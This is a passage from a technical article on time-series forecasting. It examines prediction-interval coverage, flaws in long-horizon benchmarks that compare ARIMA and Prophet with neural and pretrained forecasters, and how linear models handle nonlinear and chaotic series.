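$$h\sigma^2+\frac{h^2\sigma^2}{n}=h\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{h}{n}\right)$$

When the slope is estimated from 96 past changes, an 80% interval that uses only hσ² covers 77% of outcomes at step 12 and 70% at step 48. Coverage falls because the software treats the estimated slope as the true one, as Prophet does by default, not because the series has changed.

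Choosing the wrong model can do more damage. The process with φ = 0.7 had a twelve-step interval of 96.6 to 103.7. Given a short history, the software might instead select a random walk, which would forecast 110 at every step, with an interval of about 100.4 to 119.6 at step 12. The two intervals hardly overlap, and neither accounts for the possibility that the other model is right. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) notes that intervals can also be too narrow because forecasts of new data are often less accurate than the model's fit to old data suggests.

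### Measured coverage

In *Prediction intervals too narrow*, republished on R-bloggers, Hyndman reports that nominal 95% intervals from exponential smoothing models may cover only 71 to 87% of outcomes. The causes he lists, including uncertain parameters and the choice of model, also apply to ARIMA.

In a 48-step version of Ebrahim and colleagues' simulation, AutoARIMA's 80% intervals covered 76% of outcomes over steps 1 to 12 and 72% over steps 25 to 48. For the pretrained forecaster TimesFM-3, coverage fell from 79% to 76%. These declines are modest, but the simulated series followed the same rules throughout the forecast. Real series can change in ways that can't be predicted from their history, so coverage could well fall further.

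Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in averages like these. In the main simulation, which had a 12-step horizon, some series jumped sharply in level during the history. The jump inflated the estimated noise, and the classical methods' 80% intervals covered 97% or more of outcomes on those series. TimesFM-3's coverage averaged close to 80% but ranged from 58 to 92% depending on the process and the length of the history.

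*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested five pretrained forecasters, the neural network N-BEATS and AutoARIMA on six real datasets, up to 64 steps ahead. Its main measure is the average gap between the stated and actual share of outcomes that fell below each predicted decile. For the pretrained models, this gap was mostly around 5 percentage points or less. It grew with the horizon on most datasets, and on monthly patent counts it was 15 points or more for every model.

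The study concludes that pretrained models are better calibrated than ARIMA, but its ARIMA results look suspect. ARIMA's intervals were far too wide on five of the six datasets, whereas forecast intervals are usually too narrow. They were also about twice the correct width on simulated independent noise, where ARIMA had the most accurate point forecasts of all seven models. Estimating the spread of independent noise is one of the easiest forecasting tasks, so the study more likely made a mistake in producing the intervals than exposed a weakness in ARIMA. The comparison with ARIMA therefore deserves little weight, though this doesn't affect the pretrained models' own scores.

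Adler and colleagues also examined 256-step forecasts, which many pretrained models produce in blocks. The simplest approach adds the median forecast for one block to the history and then forecasts the next block. This makes intervals too narrow because the model treats those medians as observed data. For a random walk forecast one step at a time, the same approach would give an error standard deviation of 2 at every step, but the correct value at step 12 is 6.9. ARIMA forecasts are also iterated, but the variance formula accounts for the uncertainty in earlier steps.

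Two better methods carry some of the uncertainty forward. One continues from several quantiles, and the other samples many possible paths. Models using them were still consistently overconfident at 256 steps, especially with short blocks, though sampling paths worked better than continuing from quantiles. The two models that needed no feedback, TiRex and YingLong, were generally better calibrated and showed no strong bias towards narrow or wide intervals.

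Errors grow as the horizon lengthens. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 pretrained models. The results below cover the 21 dataset configurations that have short, medium and long horizons, and give the average gap between stated and actual shares in percentage points.

| Average horizon | All steps pooled | Average step | Worst step |
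|---|---|---|---|
| 49 steps | 5.6 | 7.3 | 13.0 |
| 491 steps | 8.5 | 12.5 | 26.0 |
| 737 steps | 9.7 | 14.4 | 29.7 |

The rise in the worst-step figure is partly automatic, since the largest of 737 errors tends to exceed the largest of 49. The average error across steps is a fairer guide, and it doubles. Pooling all steps before comparing coverage with the stated share hides much of the problem. On hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, one model's coverage was wrong by up to 38 percentage points at particular hours of the day, but errors in opposite directions cancelled out, leaving a pooled error of 0.8 points.

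Adjusting all intervals by the same rule can help when they are too narrow overall. On daily Seattle traffic, for example, recalibrating on earlier forecasts raised the coverage of one model's 90% intervals from 77% to 91%. However, this kind of adjustment cannot remove errors that differ between forecast steps.

None of these measurements includes Prophet. Taylor and Letham do not expect its intervals to have exact coverage, because the intervals rely on the strong assumption that trends will keep changing as they did before. Their own test measured only point errors.

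"Forecasting at Scale", the paper that introduced Prophet, recommends judging accuracy with a form of rolling-origin evaluation rather than variance formulas, which are right only if the model is correct. The forecast origins are usually spaced half a horizon apart, and a smooth curve is fitted to the errors as a function of the lead time h. The same past forecasts can be used to check the coverage of prediction intervals, whichever method produced them.

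## Long-horizon accuracy against neural networks

In the best-known tests, neural networks had much lower errors than ARIMA and Prophet when forecasting several hundred steps ahead. The networks do have an advantage, but it is smaller than the published figures suggest, because the ARIMA models in these tests seem to have ignored daily and weekly cycles. On electricity demand, a forecast that repeats the last two weeks of data closes about nine-tenths of the gap between the published ARIMA result and a good learned model.

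### The published errors

*Informer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) set the pattern for these tests. Its model is a Transformer, a neural network that compares each part of its input with the other parts to determine which ones matter. These comparisons take a lot of computation when the input is long, so Informer makes the full set only where they are likely to be informative. It also outputs all future values at once instead of feeding its own forecasts back in.

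Zhou and colleagues collected most of their test data themselves. The data they collected covers two years of load and oil temperature readings from electricity transformers in two Chinese counties. The ETTh1 and ETTh2 datasets have hourly readings, and ETTm1 and ETTm2 have readings every 15 minutes.

Two later networks were tested in similar ways. *Autoformer* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) is a Transformer that repeatedly separates a smooth trend from the rest of the series and looks for lags at which the series resembles itself. *N-HiTS* (2022) does not use a Transformer. It predicts a few points on a slowly changing curve, interpolates between them, and then adds faster movements in the same way.

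The table shows squared errors on standardised data for forecasts of a single series. A forecast that always predicts the training average scores about 1 if the test period resembles the training period. The ETTh1 figures come from Zhou and colleagues, and the others come from *N-HiTS*.

| Series | Steps | ARIMA | Prophet | Informer | Autoformer | N-HiTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, hourly | 24 | 0.108 | 0.115 | 0.098 | | |
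| | 720 | 0.659 | 2.735 | 0.269 | | |
| ETTm2, every 15 minutes | 96 | 0.211 | 0.287 | 0.088 | 0.065 | 0.066 |
| | 720 | 0.366 | 0.534 | 0.300 | 0.182 | 0.157 |
| Exchange rate, daily | 96 | 0.112 | 0.828 | 0.591 | 0.241 | 0.093 |
| | 720 | 1.871 | 3.238 | 1.872 | 0.991 | 0.728 |

On ETTh1, ARIMA, Prophet and Informer have nearly the same error one day ahead. Thirty days ahead, ARIMA's error is 2.4 times Informer's and Prophet's is 10 times Informer's.

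The usual explanation in these papers is that ARIMA forecasts iteratively, so its errors accumulate. The table supports this only in part. As the horizon lengthened, the ratio of ARIMA's error to that of N-HiTS rose from 1.2 to 2.6 on the exchange rate but fell from 3.2 to 2.3 on ETTm2. Prophet doesn't iterate, yet it did worse than ARIMA in every row. At 96 days on the exchange rate, ARIMA was more accurate than both Transformers.

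### Baselines without the right cycles

Zhou and colleagues do not give the orders or seasonal period of their ARIMA models, or say how often they refitted them. For the method, they cite a paper on predicting stock prices, where models seldom include a seasonal pattern. Some of the results also look wrong. On ETTh2, ARIMA's squared error fell from 3.554 at 24 steps to 2.878 at 720, while its mean absolute error rose from 0.445 to 1.044. A few very inaccurate forecasts probably account for most of the squared error.

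Cui, Xie and Zheng (2021), in *Historical Inertia*, forecast the next H values by copying the last H, using Informer's datasets and scaling. For a 24-hour forecast, this is the seasonal naive rule with a daily period, or ARIMA(0,0,0)(0,1,0)₂₄. Its error on ETTh1 was 0.046, less than half that of the published ARIMA (0.108) or Informer (0.098).

The contrast is larger on the electricity use of a single customer. For a forecast of 168 hours, copying the previous week had an error of 0.328, compared with 0.447 for Informer and 1.032 for ARIMA. An ARIMA model with a seasonal difference at lag 168 and no coefficients to estimate would also have had an error of 0.328. The published ARIMA result is therefore very weak evidence of how accurate seasonal ARIMA can be on such data.

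Copying is not generally reliable. A 720-hour forecast covers four weeks and two days, so the copy puts Monday's values where Wednesday's should be. At that horizon, copying had an error of 1.178 on the electricity series, more than twice Informer's 0.540. A seasonal naive rule with a period of 168 hours would have kept the weekdays aligned. On ETTh2, copying also had a higher error than Informer at 720 steps, 0.449 compared with 0.277.

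The ARIMA results in *N-HiTS* come from Hyndman and Khandakar's automatic procedure, which is a better starting point. But the appendix on settings doesn't give a seasonal period, and the electricity results below suggest that the models had no useful one. Anyone who leaves StatsForecast at its default period of 1 makes the same mistake, and these results show how much accuracy they can lose.

Prophet's figures have other problems. A single Prophet fit gives the same forecast for a date whatever the forecast origin, so its average error over a fixed test period should hardly depend on the horizon. In Informer's results on ETTh1, the error rises 24-fold between 24 and 720 steps, so Zhou and colleagues presumably refitted Prophet many times, perhaps on short windows. *N-HiTS* treats the length of Prophet's history as a setting to tune. If the choices matched those for the neural networks, Prophet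 was fitted to at most 720 observations, or seven and a half days of 15-minute data. That is too short for its default weekly pattern, and a 720-step forecast would extend the trend at least as far as the history used to estimate it.

Seven of the 25 Prophet results in Informer are also arithmetically impossible. At 720 steps on ETTh1, the paper lists a mean squared error of 2.735 and a mean absolute error of 3.253. The mean absolute error cannot exceed the square root of the mean squared error, which here is 1.65. Prophet may well forecast poorly at these horizons, since a small error in its final slope grows with every step, but Informer's figures are not a reliable measure of how poorly.

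### One linear layer

The Transformers soon had a stronger competitor. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, suspected that Transformers had won mainly because they forecast all horizons directly, while their competitors iterated. (Prophet was an exception.) To test this, they built the simplest direct model they could, in which each forecast is a weighted sum of the last L values:

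$$\hat y_{T+h}=\sum_{j=0}^{L-1} w_{h,j}\,y_{T-j}$$

The model has separate weights for each horizon h and uses the same weights for every series in a dataset. Suppose a town used 500 megawatts at noon today, a Friday, and 440 at noon last Saturday. A model with a weight of 0.4 on the first value and 0.6 on the second forecasts 0.4 × 500 + 0.6 × 440 = 464 for noon tomorrow. With L = 336, the usual setting in the study, the model can use any hour of the last two weeks. For a 720-hour forecast, it has 336 × 720 weights, or about 242,000.

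Zeng and colleagues also tried two variants. DLinear splits the input into a moving average and a remainder and applies separate weights to each. NLinear subtracts the last value from the whole input, forecasts, and adds the value back.

On nine datasets, the best of these linear models beat the best of five Transformers at almost every horizon, by margins from under 1% to nearly 50%. The table compares 336-step forecasts from DLinear and FEDformer, generally the most accurate of the five Transformers. It also includes the ARIMA results from *N-HiTS*. The two papers list matching errors for Autoformer, so their figures should be comparable.

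| Data | Last value repeated | ARIMA | FEDformer | DLinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 321 customers | 1.617 | 1.311 | 0.214 | 0.169 |
| Road traffic, 862 sensors | 2.791 | 2.096 | 0.621 | 0.436 |
| Exchange rates, 8 countries | 0.305 | 2.298 | 0.460 | 0.305 |
| Weather, 21 measurements | 0.377 | 0.330 | 0.339 | 0.265 |
| ETTm2, 7 measurements | 0.412 | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.281 |

On electricity and traffic, which have strong daily and weekly cycles, ARIMA was only somewhat better than repeating the last value, and worse than forecasting the training average would normally be. Cui and colleagues got an error of 0.247 on the same electricity customers by copying the last 336 hours, though they split the training and test data slightly differently. Repeating the cycles therefore closes about 93% of the gap between ARIMA's error of 1.311 and DLinear's 0.169. Learned weights account for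 the rest, which is still a useful gain because it reduces the error by 32%, from 0.247 to 0.169.

On weather, where copying a cycle matters less, ARIMA was slightly more accurate than FEDformer. On exchange rates, ARIMA's mean absolute error was 0.467, slightly below FEDformer's 0.500, but its squared error was five times as large. A few extreme forecasts must again be responsible. Models with two ordinary differences could produce such forecasts because these models extend the latest slope, here for 336 days.

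### How the linear model differs from ARIMA

An ARIMA forecast is also a weighted sum of past values, plus a constant in some models. Moving-average terms don't change this, because past errors are calculated from past values. The success of a linear layer therefore points to differences in how the two methods choose their weights, and gives no reason to think that long-horizon forecasts of these series need a nonlinear model.

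One difference is that the linear layer uses a longer input. With a daily period, AutoARIMA's usual limits let its autoregressive and differencing terms reach back at most 79 hours, which excludes the same hour last week, 168 hours ago. Its moving-average terms use older values, but their few coefficients cannot single out one weekday. The linear layer has a separate weight for each of the last 336 hours, so it can use both the daily and weekly cycles.

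The linear layer is also fitted directly, with separately estimated weights for each step, whereas ARIMA's weights at step 720 follow from the few coefficients that fit best at step 1. A single short series usually has too little data to estimate so many parameters. But if 70% of the electricity data go to training, each customer supplies about 17,400 windows of input and outcome, and the 321 customers together supply 5.6 million. The windows overlap heavily, so they contain much less information than 5.6 million independent examples would. Pooling the customers still helps explain why direct forecasts can work here, although they did worse than iterated ones at 24 months in Marcellino and colleagues' test of single economic series.

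Zeng and colleagues did not run ARIMA or fit their linear model separately to each series, so their results cannot show how much each difference contributes.

Some results depend on the length of the input. Zeng and colleagues gave the linear models 336 steps but the Transformers only 96, saying that the Transformers overfitted longer inputs. When the plain linear model also had 96 steps, it lost narrowly to FEDformer at all four horizons on ETTh1, with an error of 0.515 against 0.506 at the 720-step horizon, for example. On exchange rates, it still won easily with 96 steps, with an error of 0.763 against 1.195.

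The variants are closer to each other, and to ARIMA, than their names suggest. A moving average is itself a weighted sum. If M is the matrix that computes it, A the weights on the trend and B the weights on the remainder, then DLinear's forecast is

$$AMx+B(x-Mx)=\big[AM+B(I-M)\big]x$$

which is a single set of weights on the input x. DLinear can therefore produce exactly the same forecasts as the plain linear model. Any difference in accuracy comes from how training finds the weights.

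NLinear is slightly more restricted than the plain model. Because it subtracts the last value and adds it back, its weights for each horizon must sum to 1, so adding 10 to every past value adds 10 to every forecast. ARIMA models with an ordinary difference and no constant have the same property. This property helped at long horizons. At 720 steps, NLinear's error was 29% lower than the plain model's on ETTh1 and 44% lower on ETTh2, whose level had shifted between training and test data.

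Other experiments in the study help explain why the early Transformers did badly. In one, shuffling the input values before forecasting raised the linear model's error on ETTh1 by 81%, FEDformer's by 73% and Informer's by only 2%. A model that forecasts almost equally well from shuffled data makes little use of recent movements or of the position in the daily cycle. In another, Zeng and colleagues removed parts of Informer in stages until only one linear layer remained. The error at 96 steps on ETTh1 fell at each stage, from 0.865 to 0.400.

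*Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023) also finds that the linear mapping from past to future accounts for much of the accuracy of more recent designs on these benchmarks, because it learns periodic patterns well. It reports that linear models struggle with series that have no regular cycle and with datasets whose series have different periods. The second weakness arises because the series share the same weights. A large weight on the value 24 hours earlier suits a series with a daily cycle but can cause errors on one that repeats every 20 hours. ARIMA avoids this problem because each series gets its own coefficients and seasonal period.

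### GIFT-Eval by horizon

The 2024 benchmark GIFT-Eval covers more subjects than the earlier tests. Aksu and colleagues divide each model's CRPS by that of a seasonal naive forecast, so a value below 1 means the model did better than the naive forecast. The medium tasks require forecasts of 480 or 600 steps, and the long tasks 720 or 900.

| Model | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoARIMA | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
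| PatchTST | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| TimesFM, 2024 version | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Chronos, large | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Moirai, large | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

PatchTST is a Transformer that Aksu and colleagues trained on each dataset, while the last three models are pretrained. AutoARIMA's score was 24% higher than PatchTST's on short tasks and 93% higher on long ones. This is better evidence against ARIMA than Informer's results, because here AutoARIMA at least beat the seasonal naive rule. It also shows that the linear-layer result applied to particular Transformers and that later ones could do well at long horizons.

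The change from the short to the medium column partly reflects different data. The short column averages 55 combinations of dataset and frequency, while the other two average 21 each. Yearly, quarterly and monthly series appear only in the short column.

The seasonal naive rule may also become easier to beat on CRPS as the horizon grows. By the thirtieth daily cycle, its standard prediction intervals are √30, or about 5.5, times as wide as on the first day. If the daily pattern is stable, these intervals are far too wide, and CRPS penalises the extra width. Any model with sensible intervals then scores much better than the seasonal naive rule, even if their central forecasts are similar.

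The differences are much smaller in MAPE, which measures only the error of the central forecasts. On long tasks, AutoARIMA's MAPE was 1.04 times that of the seasonal naive rule, and PatchTST's was 0.96 times. MAPE has flaws, including a bias toward low forecasts, so the networks' central forecasts may be better than these numbers suggest. But the small gap in MAPE makes it likely that part of the large gap in CRPS comes from the width of the intervals.

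On GIFT-Eval's monthly series, by contrast, AutoARIMA had the lowest MAPE of the 18 models in the main comparison, 21% below the seasonal naive rule. Its CRPS ratio was 0.77, close to the best score, TimesFM's 0.74. AutoARIMA is thus weak in this benchmark mainly on data recorded hourly or more often, where several cycles overlap.

GIFT-Eval has no results for Prophet. Its statistical models are AutoARIMA, AutoETS, AutoTheta and the two naive rules.

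### Forecasting in a single pass

In 2024, TimesFM and Chronos were about as accurate as PatchTST on short tasks and much less accurate on longer ones. Aksu and colleagues attribute this to the models' use of their own forecasts as input. The results only partly fit this explanation. Moirai, which the explanation does not cover, also did worse relative to PatchTST on the longer tasks, though the decline was smaller. And if feedback were the main cause, the gap should keep growing with the horizon, but TimesFM's error score was 57% higher than PatchTST's on medium tasks and 50% higher on long ones. PatchTST also had an advantage unrelated to feedback, because it was trained on earlier data from the same dataset.

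Newer models avoid feeding their predictions back in as inputs. According to Google Research's announcement of TimesFM-3, the August 2026 version, the model produces its whole forecast in a single forward pass and outperforms other models on major benchmarks.

The calibration tests in the previous section suggest that avoiding feedback helps but that long horizons remain hard for pretrained models. An overall rank averages over many horizons, so TimesFM-3 could still be weak at 720 steps despite ranking first on fev-bench.

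The 2024 breakdown predates Chronos-2, TiRex and TimesFM-3, which are more accurate overall than the models in the table. AutoARIMA has therefore probably fallen further behind on long hourly tasks, but the 2024 figures don't measure how much further.

### How much the datasets can show

The main objection to the Informer-type benchmarks is that they contain few independent tests. Each univariate result in *Informer* concerns one target series. The ETTh1 test period is four months, or about 2,880 hours, which is enough for only four non-overlapping 720-hour forecasts. Zhou and colleagues start a new forecast every hour, which produces thousands of errors to average but hardly any more independent evidence.

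The datasets are also similar. Of the nine that Zeng and colleagues used, four come from the same electricity transformer project, one records electricity use and one records road traffic. Daily cycles dominate such data, so a method that repeats them well will do well on most of the benchmark. GIFT-Eval is more varied, with 23 datasets from seven fields, and PatchTST still clearly beat AutoARIMA on it, but only 21 of its 97 tasks have a long horizon.

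Small changes in model variant or input length can also change how the models rank. At 720 steps on ETTh1, FEDformer scored 0.506. The plain linear model scored 0.515 with 96 steps of input and 0.624 with 336, while NLinear scored 0.440 with 336. A researcher could report a linear model as better or worse than FEDformer by choosing the variant. Zeng and colleagues argue that each family should get the input length that suits it. That is reasonable if researchers choose the length on validation data, but it makes a difference of a few percent between two published models hard to interpret.

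Most of the horizons have many steps but cover a month or less. Only two of the nine datasets test forecasts of more than a year, and they give opposite results. For exchange rates 720 days ahead, N-HiTS had an error of 0.798, about 3% lower than the 0.823 from repeating the last value. DLinear did better, with 0.643, but the plain linear model had an error of 0.964 and NLinear 1.033, so DLinear's result may be partly luck.

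The learned models were much more accurate at forecasting the share of US patients with influenza-like illness 60 weeks ahead. NLinear had an error of 1.819 and N-HiTS 2.137, compared with 5.893 for repeating the last value and 6.648 for ARIMA. Influenza has a strong yearly cycle, and an ARIMA model that used it should do at least as well as repeating the last value, so here too the ARIMA baseline probably lacked the right seasonal period. The test data cover 193 weeks, enough for three non-overlapping 60-week forecasts.

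## Nonlinear series and what linear models miss

The long-horizon benchmarks mostly contain regular cycles, which a weighted sum of past values can reproduce. Series with nonlinear dynamics are a harder test, because no fixed set of weights describes them. Neither ARIMA nor Prophet can represent these dynamics, but how much accuracy they lose depends heavily on the noise in the data and on the horizon.

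### What each method can represent

An ARIMA model's forecasts depend linearly on the past, so a shock of −10 has the opposite effect of a shock of 10, and a shock of 20 has twice the effect. A shock also has the same effect whether the series is high or low. Prophet's trend can bend, and its logistic version can level off, but those shapes depend only on the date.

| Pattern | Seasonal ARIMA | Prophet |
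|---|---|---|
| Growth by a constant percentage | Yes, after taking logarithms | Yes, after taking logarithms |
| A trend that changes slope | Adapts afterwards, if differenced | Yes, with a changepoint |
| Growth towards a known ceiling | Only roughly | Yes |
| Deviations that persist for a few steps | Yes | No |
| Different rules at high and low values | No | No |
| Chaos | No | No |

Logarithms are the usual remedy for multiplicative growth. If sales grow by 5% a month, their logarithm rises by 0.049 a month, which is a straight line. A December peak 30% above trend adds 0.26 to the logarithm whether the shop is small or large. The Box-Cox transform generalises this:

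$$w_t=\begin{cases}(y_t^{\lambda}-1)/\lambda & \lambda\neq 0\\ \ln y_t & \lambda=0\end{cases}$$

With λ = 1 the series keeps its shape, λ = 0.5 amounts to a square root, and λ = 0 is the logarithm. The forecaster fits the model to the transformed series w and converts the forecasts back. If the errors are normally distributed on the transformed scale, converting the mean forecast back gives the median on the original scale. For example, suppose the forecast of the logarithm is 5.0, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Converting it back gives a median of 148, while the mean is 148 × exp(0.4²/2), or about 161. A firm that adds up such forecasts over many products needs the mean, and would underestimate the total by about 8% if it used the median.

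Some nonlinear dynamics also become linear after a transform. If x_t = 2(x_{t-1})^0.9, for example, the logarithms follow an ordinary autoregression with a coefficient of 0.9. But Box-Cox transforms, which include the logarithm, preserve the order of values, so they can't make the dynamics linear if the next value first rises and then falls as the current value increases.

### A series with no linear pattern

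The logistic map is the standard example of such a relationship:

$$x_{t+1}=4x_t(1-x_t)$$

Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, 0.5376, 0.9943, 0.0225 and 0.0879. There is no noise, and each value determines the next one exactly. (The map is unrelated to Prophet's logistic trend, which is a smooth curve in time.)

The autocorrelation of this series is nevertheless zero at every lag. Any two values equally far above and below 0.5 have the same next value. For example, 0.3 and 0.7 are both followed by 0.84. The two values in each pair are also equally common in the long run, so a straight line fitted to current and next values is flat. The same argument applies at longer lags because all later values are also the same for both.

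This series has no autocorrelation, so the best linear forecast is always the mean, 0.5, with a root mean squared error of 0.354. AutoARIMA would treat a long run of the series as pure noise around a constant, and the usual check for autocorrelation in the residuals would not detect a problem. Prophet could do no better in the long run, because the date doesn't help predict the value either.

A regression on the previous value and its square would forecast the next value perfectly. Four consecutive values, such as 0.3, 0.84, 0.5376 and 0.9943, are enough to find its three coefficients. ARIMA has difficulty here because of its linear form, so more data would not help.

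### Why the advantage fades

Even someone who knows the rule exactly cannot forecast this series far ahead from an imperfect measurement. Each step multiplies a small error in x by about |4 − 8x|, the absolute slope of the map. This factor is close to 4 near the ends of the range and close to 0 in the middle, and its geometric average is 2. An initial error of one in a million should reach the size of the whole range after about 20 steps, since 2²⁰ is about a million. The table compares the true series, which starts at 0.3, with a forecast that uses the correct rule but starts at 0.300001.

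| Steps ahead | True value | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08795 | 0.08793 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 | 0.0005 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.909 |

At step 20, forecasting the mean, 0.5, would have been off by 0.442, less than half the true model's error. Once the true model's forecast has diverged from the series, it behaves like an unrelated draw from the same distribution, so its expected squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.125 for the mean.

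A careful forecaster would run the true model from many plausible starting values and average the results. That average is nearly exact for the first few steps and then approaches 0.5, so a nonlinear model can have an enormous advantage at short range and none at long range. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more accurately extends the useful range by only ten steps.

The Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which small errors grow. *Position* (Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) defines chaos as motion that stays within bounds and has at least one positive exponent. The Lyapunov time is the inverse of the largest exponent, and a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7 in that time. For the logistic map, the Lyapunov time is 1.44 steps, so 20 steps are about 14 Lyapunov times.

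### Threshold models

Few business series look like the logistic map, but many could plausibly follow different rules in different conditions. Unemployment, for example, tends to rise quickly in recessions and fall slowly afterwards. A threshold autoregression models this with two linear rules, one for observations above a threshold and one for those below it. To fit one, the software tries many candidate thresholds. For each candidate, it runs a separate regression on each group and adds up the squared errors. It keeps the threshold with the smallest total, usually requiring a minimum share of observations on each side.

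The earlier threshold example, in which a current value y leads to 20 + 0.9y up to 100 and to 150 − 0.5y above it, ends up alternating between 96.6 and 106.9. The linear rule 203.4 − y reproduces this alternation exactly, so the two models look the same until something disturbs the series. Suppose a shock pushes it to 120:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold model | 120 | 90 | 101 | 99.5 | 109.6 | 95.2 | 105.7 |
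| Linear rule | 120 | 83.4 | 120 | 83.4 | 120 | 83.4 | 120 |

The threshold model returns to its old cycle, while the linear rule keeps the larger swings forever. If the linear rule's coefficient were between −1 and 0, the effect of the shock would fade, but the forecasts would also settle at a constant. No linear model can both recover from a shock and keep cycling. Durstewitz and colleagues list stable oscillations and chaos among the things linear systems cannot produce, and note that piecewise-linear models can.

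Forecasting several steps ahead takes more care with a threshold model than with ARIMA. If the current value is 110, the one-step forecast is 95, and feeding that back into the model gives 105.5 for the second step. But if the noise has a standard deviation of 10, there is a 31% chance that the next value will exceed 100 and the other rule will apply. Averaging over all possible next values gives a second-step forecast of 99.6, almost 6 lower. Feeding mean forecasts back into an ARIMA model doesn't cause this bias because its equation is linear. With a nonlinear model, the software should simulate many paths and average them.

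### Testing for nonlinearity

A forecaster can test for nonlinearity before fitting a more complicated model. One simple test has three steps:

1. Fit a linear autoregression and save the residuals.
2. Regress the residuals on the same past values together with their squares, and with cross-products if there are several lags.
3. Multiply the R² of this second regression, the share of variance it explains, by the number of observations.

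If the series is linear with well-behaved errors, the test statistic follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, with as many degrees of freedom as there are added terms. With one added term, a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. On 50 observations of the logistic map, the squared term explains the residuals completely, so R² is 1 and the statistic is 50, although the autocorrelation check detected no autocorrelation in the same series.

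Testing a threshold model against a linear one requires higher critical values than usual, because the search over thresholds will always find one that improves the fit, even in a linear series. Outliers and sudden breaks can also make a nonlinearity test significant when the dynamics are linear. A firm that tests 1,000 linear series at the 5% level should expect about 50 false positives.

### Economic series

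Two large comparisons suggest how much nonlinear models help on economic data. In the first, published in 1998, James Stock and Mark Watson applied 49 methods to 215 monthly US series from 1959 to 1996, forecasting 1, 6 and 12 months ahead. The methods included autoregressions, exponential smoothing, neural networks and smooth transition autoregressions, which resemble threshold models but move gradually from one rule to the other.

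The best single method overall was a linear autoregression with a preliminary test of whether to difference the series. AutoARIMA's first steps are very similar. Combining forecasts from several methods improved on the autoregression, so the other models did add some information.

Timo Teräsvirta, Dick van Dijk and Marcelo Medeiros re-examined the question in 2005 with 47 monthly series from the G7 economies. This time, smooth transition models generally forecast better than linear autoregressions, while the results for neural networks were mixed. The main change was that the researchers selected each specification from the data and updated it over time, whereas earlier studies had mostly applied a fixed set of specifications to every series. Their smooth transition models also beat several with fixed specifications.

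The two results are compatible. Nonlinear models can help on economic series if they are carefully specified, but may well do worse than linear models when applied automatically to every series. The 1998 result is more relevant to a firm with thousands of series and few analysts. Neither study covers modern global neural networks.

### Benchmarks of simulated chaos

Simulated chaotic systems are a cleaner test of nonlinear forecasting because the researcher knows the rule behind the data and can generate as much data as necessary. Gilpin (2021), in *Chaos as an interpretable benchmark for forecasting and data-driven modelling*, collected 131 chaotic systems of differential equations from published research, including models of the atmosphere, neurons and food webs. Gilpin trained 16 forecasting methods on ten typical cycles of each system and scored them on the next two.

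The comparison included ARIMA, AutoARIMA and Prophet. N-BEATS and a Transformer had the lowest median errors, and N-BEATS did best overall. Gilpin charts the errors of every method but gives no figures for ARIMA or Prophet, so it is unclear how much worse they did. Prophet did well on the torus, the only system in the collection that is not chaotic. The torus's motion combines regular cycles whose periods have no common multiple, which suits a model built from sine waves.

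When Gilpin added noise, all the methods lost accuracy and the differences between them shrank, as one would expect from the logistic map. This limits how far the rankings apply to noisy business data.

In a later, larger study, *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems*, Gilpin (2023) tested 24 methods on 135 systems, with forecasts of up to 50 cycles. The methods again included ARIMA and AutoARIMA, but not Prophet. The best models included N-BEATS, its relative N-HiTS, a Transformer and an LSTM (a type of recurrent network). They stayed accurate for an average of 14 Lyapunov times, compared with about 5 for typical methods before large machine-learning models.

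ARIMA was not among the top models, though it did comparatively well for a classical method. Gilpin attributes this to its ability to model oscillations. An autoregression with two lags can reproduce any single sine wave exactly, and many chaotic systems loop around in a roughly regular way for a while. Exponential smoothing did much worse. Methods with a trend tend to find a small slope in the training data and extend it, while the true series stays within fixed bounds. Prophet's default trend would probably have the same problem at long horizons, but this benchmark did not test it.

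The figure of 14 Lyapunov times depends on very clean data. An error grows about 1.2 million-fold over that time, so the forecast must start with an error of roughly one part in a million. Simulations can provide that precision, but sales records and most sensors can't. With a measurement error of 1%, the same calculation gives only 4 or 5 Lyapunov times, even for the true model.

A nonlinear model's advantage can also be larger at later steps than at the first. The logistic map jumps across its whole range in one step, but these simulated systems move smoothly, with 100 observations per cycle, so a straight-line approximation works well over one step and its errors build up later. On real data, NeuralProphet's hidden layers likewise helped mainly at longer horizons.

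### Forecasting chaos without training on it

The networks in these benchmarks were trained on each system separately. Zhang and Gilpin (2024), in *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems*, tested whether Chronos, a pretrained forecaster, could predict such systems without that training. They gave it 512 observations of one variable from each of 135 systems and had it predict the next 300, equal to ten Lyapunov times. As far as they know, no pretrained forecaster had been trained on trajectories from these classic systems, so contamination is less of a concern than with public business data.

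The three largest versions of Chronos beat every network trained on the same 512 points except N-BEATS, and their forecasts stayed accurate for up to about one Lyapunov time. This is far below the 14 Lyapunov times in the earlier benchmark, but the task was harder because Chronos received one variable at a time instead of all of them, and the threshold for an accurate forecast was stricter. The comparison did not include ARIMA or Prophet.

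Chronos often did this by copying. It found a stretch of the history that resembled the most recent values and repeated what had followed. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, turned this into a method of its own:

1. Take the last D observations.
2. Find the earlier run of D observations closest to them.
3. Copy whatever came after that run as the forecast.

With D = 1, suppose the latest value of the logistic map is 0.3 and the closest earlier value is 0.302. Parroting copies the values that followed 0.302, which were 0.843, 0.529 and 0.997. The correct values are 0.840, 0.538 and 0.994, so the forecast is close even though the method doesn't know the map's rule. Its error will still grow with the horizon. Unlike the seasonal naive rule, which always copies the last season, parroting copies from the closest match each time.

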